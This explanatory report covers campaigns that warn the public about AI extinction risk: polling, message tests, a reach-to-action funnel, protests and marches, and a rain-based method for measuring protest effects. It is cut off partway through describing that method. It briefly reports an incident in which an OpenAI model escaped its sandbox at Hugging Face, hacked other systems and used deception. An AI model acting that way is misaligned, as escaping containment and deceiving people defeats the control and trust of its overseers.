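# Public outreach on AI existential risk: how far each channel reaches, how it fails, and how to choose among them

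## What counts as public outreach on AI existential risk, and what is it meant to change?

Public outreach on AI existential risk means trying to convince ordinary people that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and to get them to do something about it. Campaigners reach the public through channels such as marches, sponsored online videos, advertisements, books and films. Briefing legislators and recruiting researchers are separate work, although the same donors fund them.

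The warnings mostly concern superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. Some of the people giving them helped develop AI. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, signed a public warning about extinction from AI, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 report *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

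### From experts to the public

For about a decade, the people who worried about this risk talked mainly to other experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions that the danger was real. People who went through the programmes these donors funded found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and government. Transformer's late 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game" and lists its gains, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and campaigners could reasonably conclude that a rule without public backing is easy to undo.

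Experts began to address the public directly in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement aimed only to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it. Both efforts relied on the standing of the people who signed and gave ordinary readers little to do beyond adding their names.

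Street protest began in the same month. Joep Meindertsma, who had put his job on hold because of the risk, founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht, and on 23 May 2023 the group held its first demonstration, at Microsoft's premises in Brussels. PauseAI (2023) explained the choice of target by Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, and asked governments to call a summit on AI risk and to pause development. A year later it coordinated protests in thirteen countries, by the account in PauseAI's *About Us*. Stop AI, another activist group, also campaigns against superintelligence, and in 2025 a handful of activists held hunger strikes aimed at the AI companies. None of this yet amounted to a mass movement. Social Change Lab, which studies how protest movements grow, judged in June 2025 that people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, in Waging Nonviolence's *Where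 is the AI safety movement?*

Advocates turned to mass media in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, began paying YouTube creators to cover the subject. The Future of Life Institute started a fund for digital media and has backed 30 projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A documentary, *The AI Doc*, followed. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, began looking into which messages might move people.

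ControlAI's leaders prefer channels that a campaign can expand by spending more, such as advertising. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a 2026 appeal for funds ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), they praise the book and the one-sentence statement but point out that a campaign can't repeat such successes by spending more. They also say that a one-off statement brings a spike of press coverage that soon ends. In more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, they found that most of the lawmakers had never heard of the 2023 statement.

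### The chain from reach to policy

Campaigners expect outreach to work in steps. A message reaches people, some of them pay attention, and some of those come to believe it. For a smaller number the issue becomes salient, meaning they rank it high among the problems they care about. A few of those people act, perhaps by writing to a legislator or changing their vote, and if enough act, policy changes.

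People drop out at every step, and the losses compound. Suppose a video about AI risk appears on a million people's screens. The rates below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Step | Share of the people at the previous step | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: the video appears on their screen | | 1,000,000 |
| Attention: they watch enough to take in the point | 20% | 200,000 |
| Belief: they accept a claim they did not accept before | 10% | 20,000 |
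| Salience: they now count it among the issues that matter most | 20% | 4,000 |
| Action: they write to a legislator | 10% | 400 |

None of these rates is especially pessimistic, yet the million viewers produce only 400 letters, fewer than one for each of the 435 members of the US House of Representatives. Doubling the share of viewers who believe the message does as much good as doubling the audience, and may cost far less. When almost everyone drops out at one step, a bigger audience achieves very little.

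ControlAI's own figures suggest that the example is roughly right. In its funding appeal, ControlAI reports about 200 million impressions (an impression is one showing of a message to one person), 180,000 email subscribers, and 30,000 people who sent their lawmakers over 200,000 messages in total. That is 150 letter-writers per million impressions. But one person may account for many impressions, and ControlAI reckons that people need to see a message at least seven to ten times before they remember it. If each person accounted for ten impressions, the campaign reached 20 million people, and 1,500 per million wrote to their lawmakers. The invented 400 falls between these two rates. Even among email subscribers, only about 2% respond when ControlAI asks them to act.

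It is harder to say how much the letters then achieve. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on a forum for donors and charity researchers, estimates that these alone brought in perhaps five to ten parliamentary supporters for ControlAI's campaign statement. That is at least a thousand emails per politician, and signing a statement is much less than passing a law. Face-to-face briefings look much more productive. ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of briefings, since politicians who agree to a meeting are likely to be more open to persuasion than those who merely receive an email. Still, it shows why lobbying is a serious alternative use of the same money.

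80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, cites surveys in which over 90% of US congressional staff said a visit or a personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Form letters have much less influence, so a campaign that makes writing effortless will collect more letters, but each one will do less to persuade the member.

Influence is also less orderly than a chain. People who hear a message repeat it to friends who never saw the original, and a legislator may react to an opinion poll without receiving any letters. ControlAI's leaders give weight to these routes. They think governments rarely take bold positions on their own and mostly follow the mood around them, which includes the news, conversations with colleagues and family, and the expected result of the next election.

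### Why concern is not enough

Surveys of worry about AI look very encouraging to campaigners. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of US voters in October 2026 thought AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. About eight in ten adults call it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

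But AI ranks below many other issues when pollsters ask about them together. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. In Gallup's long-running survey *Most Important Problem*, Americans name the country's biggest problem in their own words. Gallup has no separate category for AI, but in autumn 2026 about 1% of people named the advance of computers and technology, compared with 26% who named the government and 17% who named the cost of living.

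The two surveys differ so much partly because of their question formats. Pew's respondents could call as many issues very important as they liked, so 44% is a high estimate of concern about AI. Gallup's method underestimates it, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "jobs". Even Pew's figure is weak evidence of concern about extinction, because voters who care about AI may have something else in mind. In Pew's survey, 61% disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary, the Seismic Foundation's research found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

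Salience matters because politicians can safely ignore a majority that will have forgotten the subject by election day. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations, draws on political science to argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions settle it among themselves. On AI, that favours whoever is best organised. Transformer reported that technology investors and executives launched a network of political funds in August 2025, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour fast development. People who worry about AI but vote on other issues, such as grocery prices, do nothing to offset that spending.

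According to 80,000 Hours, AI risk would have to be the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third, for the US government to stop a race towards superintelligence and press China to do the same. ControlAI's leaders list several conditions for the ban they want, one of which is that extinction risk from AI rank among the top ten issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. AI's rank of eleventh of 16 on Pew's list isn't directly comparable with that target, because Pew asked about AI in general.

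ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation disagree about what the public needs to believe. ControlAI's leaders think that a vague dislike of AI is useless and sometimes harmful. A ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and they argue that only a public that understands the threat of extinction would hold a government to it when half-measures are on offer. They point to environmentalism, which made its cause very prominent but, in their view, lost focus and opposed nuclear power, which would have helped. Seismic's Trippenbach and colleagues would start with jobs and children, partly because extinction came last of six themes in their own message test. They expect that a public roused by everyday harms will demand rules that also reduce the larger risk. The main open question is whether people who mobilise over jobs would later back limits on superintelligence. A message test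 cannot answer it, because it measures which wording people find compelling today.

People also disagree about where the chain is weakest. ControlAI's leaders say the main bottleneck is basic awareness, because most people have never heard the problem explained plainly. That may be less true now than when they wrote it. By September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. People can follow that news without understanding why some researchers expect extinction, but the figure and the polls on worry together suggest that more people now drop out later in the chain, between belief and salience.

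### How outreach fails

A failure mode is a specific way in which outreach falls short or does harm. Campaigners need to know which one they face because the remedies differ. More advertising money helps when nobody has seen a message, does nothing for a message that people have seen and dismissed, and makes matters worse if the message is driving people away. View counts alone cannot separate these cases. The main types are these:

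- Nobody sees it. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, by The Philadelphia Inquirer's count.
- Only the converted see it. This is easy to mistake for success, since people who already agree tend to watch to the end and share. Janet Oganah, a TikTok creator who attended a training programme on AI risk in Berkeley, said that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room".
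- People see it and do not believe it. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the same newspaper that he takes all sides seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".
- People believe it and do not act. Some rank other problems higher, and some see no way to help. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, said: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".
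- The message changes on the way. A US senator once asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he had jobs in mind when he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By ControlAI's account, Altman let the misreading stand and talked about employment.
- It backfires, which means that it produces the opposite of the intended effect. Violence by someone on the fringe of a movement may turn people against its moderates, and some critics of ControlAI's plan argue that earlier warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

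## Do warnings of extinction change what people believe or do?

Outreach through any channel needs an effective message, and researchers have begun to test messages about AI. On average, people raise their estimate of extinction risk after going through the case for it. But when people compare extinction with other harms from AI, they rank it last as a reason to act. These findings are compatible, because someone may accept that AI could kill everyone and still see no point in writing to a legislator about it.

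### Belief after hearing the case

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' answers to an anonymous poll before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, where they heard the case for extinction risk at length. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes and raised objections gathered from colleagues beforehand. One was that a language model learns from human writing, so it may be well placed to understand human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

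Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one range. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

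How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

| Familiarity with the argument before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

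Newcomers probably moved further because people who knew the argument had already made up their minds about it. The groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the difference. The fall among experts rests on two people and may be chance, although experts were probably also the best able to follow Kestin's objections.

The audience was already sympathetic. Before Soares spoke, the average attendee put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%. (The researchers' question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies.) 93% of attendees already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. There was also no comparison group that missed the talk. Someone who has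 just heard a warning may feel pressure to report a higher estimate, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first poll, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the average rise is too high.

The speaker also co-wrote the paper, and some of its interpretations are generous. Attendees whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident in them, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really revised their beliefs. But people swayed by a good speaker would also become more confident. A fair reading is that the warning can change the views of an interested newcomer who gives it an hour. Advertisements and short videos get much less time, and most people who see them did not choose the subject.

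### How a ranking test works

In the Seismic Foundation's message test of October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last.

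The method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which market researchers use to find out what people prefer. It works in four steps.

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. The respondent picks the most compelling of the four and the least compelling.
3. The respondent does this 15 times with different sets, and so meets each message about three times. Over the whole sample, each message appears about 3,500 times.
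4. Analysts turn the choices into scores. In the simplest version, they take the number of times people picked a message as best, subtract the number of times people picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared.

Suppose a message appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as the best of its set 1,200 times and the worst 600 times. Its score is 1,200 minus 600, divided by 3,500, or about +0.17. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero.

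MaxDiff's great advantage is that it forces people to choose between messages. When pollsters ask people to rate messages one at a time, many rate them all highly, so the ratings don't distinguish good messages from mediocre ones.

But the forced choice also means that MaxDiff can't measure persuasion. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero whatever people think of the messages. A respondent who finds all 18 messages gripping will give the same answers as one who finds them all feeble, if both rank them in the same order.

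The standard mathematical model of such choices has the same property. It gives each message a strength *u*, and the chance that someone picks a message as the best of a set of four is *e* to the power *u* for that message, divided by the sum of *e* to the power *u* over all four. If every message becomes stronger by the same amount, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor, so the chance doesn't change. The data therefore can't show whether all 18 messages would rouse the public or none would, and the ranks of extinction and jobs don't show how many people either message would persuade.

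The results also depend on the choice of messages, because only three sentences represented each theme and one poor sentence can pull down the average. In the mental health theme, a sentence about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality did badly enough to pull the whole theme below zero. Trippenbach and colleagues also kept all the messages to a similar length, which makes the comparison fair but may put extinction at a disadvantage. Most people can see at once how AI might take their job, but they are less likely to see how it might kill everyone, and one sentence is too short to explain it.

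Even so, the result was consistent. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its highest rank was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Campaigners with room for only one sentence should weigh this result when choosing what to say.

### What people will act on

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, testing 11 arguments, including ones about environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. According to the lab's summary in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, environmental harm did most to make people willing to act, job losses ranked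 much lower, and extinction came last.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports some of the lab's scores on an index of people's willingness to act after reading about a harm. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the scores relative to the highest one. If so, they show how the arguments rank and roughly how far apart they are, and a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act.

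Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a stated intention, because people in surveys may say they will act and then not do it. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it can't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about water use, or how many would have signed without reading anything. Signing a petition in the middle of a survey also takes very little effort. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had already listed the possibility that messages which work in a controlled setting may not mobilise people outside it.

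The Seismic and Social Change Lab tests produced similar results for the weakest messages but different results for the strongest, partly because they tested different lists. Seismic had no environmental theme, and the lab did not test harm to children as a separate argument, so nobody has compared the strongest message in one test with its main rivals in the other. The public mood may also have affected the answers. Anger about child safety surged in participants' comments to the lab during the week that news coverage of sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked.

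Jobs beat every other theme in the MaxDiff test, which asked people what would make them act, but scored only 58 in the British trial. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe may explain the difference. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. The difference is a reason to trust what people do over what they predict they will do.

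The essay describes the same pattern in activism. PauseAI's biggest protest drew around 300 people in London in February 2026, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is limited evidence, because signing a petition takes a minute, compared with most of a day for a march, and the residents were defending their own town.

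### A real incident

If extinction sounds far-fetched, a campaign can cite experts or point to something that has already happened. The opinion research firm Engagious tested both approaches in the summer of 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to a script so that researchers could see which parts persuaded them.

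The script for the first round, in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

Before the second round, held in August, the full story of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, became public. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and used deception. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had treated as conjecture now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

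The finding is useful, but the method was loose. Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed several things at once. The August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had drawn a weak response, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious published no group sizes or dial scores. It also did not name a client, so readers can't tell whether the sponsor wanted a particular result. That matters most for the finding that participants were unimpressed by an opposing script in praise of AI, because a sponsor who favours regulation would have had little reason to make that script strong.

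Events in September 2026 fit the focus group results fairly well. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and the Hugging Face hack was still in the news. In Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a congressman describes parents coming up to him at his daughter's hockey match to ask what was going on. Soares, who had been making the same argument for years, said that it "never broke containment until now". Because the warning and the hack were in the news together, we can't tell from this episode which one caused the reaction. An insider who gives up a job may also be easier to believe than an executive who keeps building the technology. But a counsellor in Detroit who sent the researcher's television interview to her group chats said only a small subset of her friends agreed with her.

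*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* provides better-controlled evidence that concrete stories help. It reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories described a single victim, and others used statistics to show the scale of the same problem. Every story raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it significantly more. The experiment measured concern, not action, and its examples were far less severe than extinction. Still, it gives campaigners a reason to describe a specific case before they give a probability.

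How people picture AI may also matter. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several definitions of AI. The two best definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to think of it as conscious. That could help a campaign about superintelligence, because the danger does not depend on a machine having feelings, and people who think it does may stop listening.

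Campaigners get conflicting advice about science fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that killer robots and heroic rescues make the danger seem like fantasy. But after Engagious mentioned Hollywood in its August script, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek* themselves, and the researchers thought the films gave them a familiar reference point. The true story in the same script probably helped. Without one, participants might have dismissed the idea because it resembled *Terminator*.

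### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations of why extinction fared poorly. They take all three from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate when the subject is AI. The message tests provide a rough check on these explanations.

One explanation is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world and reject the message. The evidence for this is weak when the subject is AI. In Seismic's focus groups, people discussing children kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides became public examples of harm from chatbots, and messages about children were among the most effective. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also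 beat messages about extinction. Google searches for AI and suicide jumped in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them after years near zero. The 2023 extinction statement had not produced a similar rise. The theory concerns a person's own death, so the teenagers' deaths may not count against it, but weapons of mass destruction threaten the listener too.

The nuclear film *The Day After* is another difficulty for the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success in moving the public, although it showed mass death. They explain that many people in 1983 remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war did not seem abstract. This is reasonable, but it implies that the real obstacle is unfamiliarity and that the fear of death explains little.

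Another suggestion is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic to them. Psychologists have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it. None of the tests above isolates its effect on how people respond to warnings about AI. The Engagious groups came to see catastrophe as plausible after hearing about one incident, which suggests that people can take the danger seriously without following an argument about growth rates. The bias may have more effect on how soon they expect a catastrophe. A researcher could test this by giving all participants the same scenario, but first explaining exponential growth to half of them.

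The third explanation, that extinction lacks any personal reference point, fits the evidence best. People engage with things they can connect to their own lives, such as jobs, children and local water supplies, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But people's concern extends well beyond themselves. In the Seismic test, Americans over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, though many people of that age have stopped working. People without children ranked messages about children second. In the Social Change Lab trial, people were also more willing to act on a harm that was happening now, and on one that threatened others, especially people they felt responsible for.

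The lab also measured emotions including fear and anxiety, and found that only anger predicted action. This is a problem for extinction warnings, which tend to frighten people without giving them anyone to blame. A campaign could, however, direct anger about extinction at the companies that build the technology. The lab did not assign people to feel angry, so the angrier people may already have been more inclined to act.

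Data centres also give people something to act on, however the message is worded. As the lab explained in Truthout, each one needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, all of which local officials have to approve. An angry resident therefore knows which meeting to attend. Someone who has just learned that AI might end humanity usually has nothing so useful to do, which may partly explain extinction's low score.

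If thoughts of death put people off, campaigners should soften the message. If extinction seems abstract and people can't see how to help, campaigners can keep the message and add a true story and a specific request. The evidence favours the second approach.

### Which harm to lead with

The simplest conclusion from the rankings is that campaigners should talk about something other than extinction first. Trippenbach and colleagues draw this conclusion, and so does *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. In both cases, the hope is that addressing nearer dangers will also reduce the risk of extinction.

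Trippenbach and colleagues take the outcry over chatbots and suicide as their example. Governments might respond by requiring independent audits and safety tests before a model's release, making developers legally liable and protecting whistleblowers. A regulator could also use all of these measures against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this process to environmentalism, in which separate complaints about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause.

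The main objection is that a government can often satisfy a more immediate complaint without reducing the larger risk. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court in 2022 and discovered that Google planned to cool a data centre with two million gallons of drinking water a day. After protests, Google scaled the project down, dropped water cooling and went ahead. Those changes addressed the complaint about water but did nothing to limit how capable AI becomes. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, barred under-18s from open-ended chat after facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. The ban may protect children, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

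Supporters of the indirect route know about this problem. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at measures such as age limits and parental controls, which calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity. The essay describes the overlap between everyday rules and the rules that advanced AI needs as the least proven part of its argument. ControlAI's leaders, who want a ban on superintelligence, share this worry and so insist on explaining the risk of extinction.

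Campaigns against some nearer harms are more likely than others to reduce the larger risk too. Companies need enormous computing power to train advanced AI, so campaigns that block data centres could slow development even if the campaigners care only about electricity bills. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of construction in 2025, according to the essay. But a company that loses one site can look for another, and residents who have kept a data centre out of their own town have no particular reason to oppose one elsewhere.

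The Engagious groups lend some support to each side. In July, participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe: government testing of AI systems for risks, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. A campaign for measures like these may not need to mention extinction. But none of the six would forbid companies from building superintelligence. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to race ahead, and this led most of them to support a binding international agreement, which is closer to what ControlAI wants.

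Campaigners can warn about both present harms and catastrophe. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports that warnings of catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about present harms. Engagious recommends a script that starts with jobs, children and data centres, then covers the Hugging Face incident, then catastrophe, and ends with specific policies. But Engagious assumed from the start that present harms should come first, and it did not report testing a script that opened with extinction. The August result is stronger evidence for including a real incident than for any particular order.

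In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to hear about nearer harms first, extinction first, or only one of the two. They would then ask everyone whether they support limits on superintelligence, and offer them a real chance to write to a legislator about it. They would need to contact the same people again later, because a campaign needs support that lasts. Until someone runs that test, the choice of message should depend on the policy a campaigner wants. The case for leading with nearer harms is good if the aim is safety testing or incident reports, but much weaker if the aim is a ban on superintelligence, because people can support action on every nearer harm without ever asking for a ban.

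## Whom do protests reach, and when do they backfire?

The largest protest about AI drew about a thousand people, so almost everyone who hears of these protests does so through the news or social media. Studies of much bigger protests for other causes suggest that peaceful marches can win votes and that violence loses them. The evidence is mixed on disruptive but nonviolent tactics, such as blocking a road or interrupting a conference.

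### From hunger strikes to marches

On 1 September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet soon started their own outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt development if its rivals did the same. He stopped on medical advice after fainting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025). Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, but Morgan (2026) reports that neither company responded. Those outlets write mainly for people who already follow business or technology, so the strikes probably reached few people outside that group.

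The marches of 2026 drew more people, though the numbers did not rise steadily.

| Date (2026) | City | Main organiser | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | More than 300 |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
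| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

These counts are rough. PauseAI (2026) put the February march at more than 300, while Pull the Plug, which helped organise it, estimated 500. For the November march, Yeni Şafak reported hundreds of people and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000.

Trazzi went on to lead Stop the AI Race, which asks the head of each big AI company to commit publicly to a pause if the others do. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* describes the group's first San Francisco march, and Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) describes the July one, which was twice the size. Only dozens came in September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, even though the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic researcher's resignation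 were both in the news that month. The September march fell on a Thursday and the July march on a Saturday, which may explain much of the drop.

Pull the Plug is newer and more confrontational than PauseAI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* names its founders as Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of an October 2026 Guardian report. In September one member climbed on a chair at a packed AI conference in London and spoke until staff removed her. The next month two others unfurled a banner at a hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, while a third filmed them.

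### How a small protest reaches people

Few people see a march of 300 in person. The rest of its audience comes from earned media (press coverage the campaign doesn't pay for) and from clips shared online. The Independent, The Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review covered the February march. The woman on the chair did at least as well alone. Her outburst got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and The Washington Post covered it. Nobody has published a comparable audience figure for any of the AI marches, so how much coverage an extra hundred marchers add is unknown. They may add very little, since editors decide whether to run a story about the march as a whole.

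Timing may matter more than turnout. In May 2023 a small group protested when Sam Altman spoke at University College London, and many outlets covered it. Altman was on a world tour and had met the prime minister the day before, so reporters already wanted a story about AI policy. Organisers have since timed other protests to coincide with newsworthy events. The September march in San Francisco passed a technology conference that had brought about 43,000 people to the city, and protesters gathered in several places on the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

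Coverage doesn't always carry the intended message. The Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı* gives more of the conference speech. The speaker mentioned a 10% chance that AI would wipe everyone out within ten years, but also drought caused by data centres, the Hugging Face hack and the greed of Silicon Valley billionaires. A viewer could reasonably think the protest was about water. Pull the Plug's December march was similarly broad. Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK among its supporters, and a bookkeeper on the march told ETV Bharat about lost jobs, farmland and water. PauseAI's November march was narrower, and the marchers Yeni Şafak quoted all talked about extinction or loss of control. A broad coalition can draw more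 people, but a campaigner who wants the public to hear about extinction gets more from a march on that subject alone.

Protests also reach people who already agree and are looking for something to do. In the week of the Anthropic researcher's resignation, PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin, and 681 people signed up as volunteers. Sign-ups had usually been about 50 a week and had already doubled after the Hugging Face hack. News drove at least part of the increase, and the protests may have added little, but PauseAI was already there for the newcomers to join.

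Campaigns against data centres recruit far more people than campaigns about AI risk. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity, went from 400 to 4,000 listed supporters as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. In early 2026, PauseAI UK had perhaps 100 volunteers it could rely on to turn up when asked. As with the Pennsylvania petition, joining a list takes less effort than marching, but the Scottish charity found its supporters in a country of under six million people. The two kinds of campaign have begun to mix, with groups fighting data centres travelling from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff for the December march.

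### Using rain to measure what protests achieve

Counting supporters does not show whether a protest changes anyone's mind. Places with big protests often differ from places with small ones, and people may protest because opinion is already moving their way. Researchers can't randomly assign protests to towns, but rain changes turnout almost at random, because fewer people protest in bad weather. Studies that use rain in this way are natural experiments.

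1. The researchers choose a day when people planned protests in many places at once. For each county, they compare that day's rain with what is normal there at that time of year. This matters because rainy counties may vote differently from dry ones for other reasons.
2. They check that fewer people protested where it rained unexpectedly.
3. They compare later votes in the two groups of counties. If chance alone decided where it rained, the protests should be the only systematic difference between them.
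4. They divide the difference in votes by the difference in the number of protesters, which gives an estimate of votes per protester.
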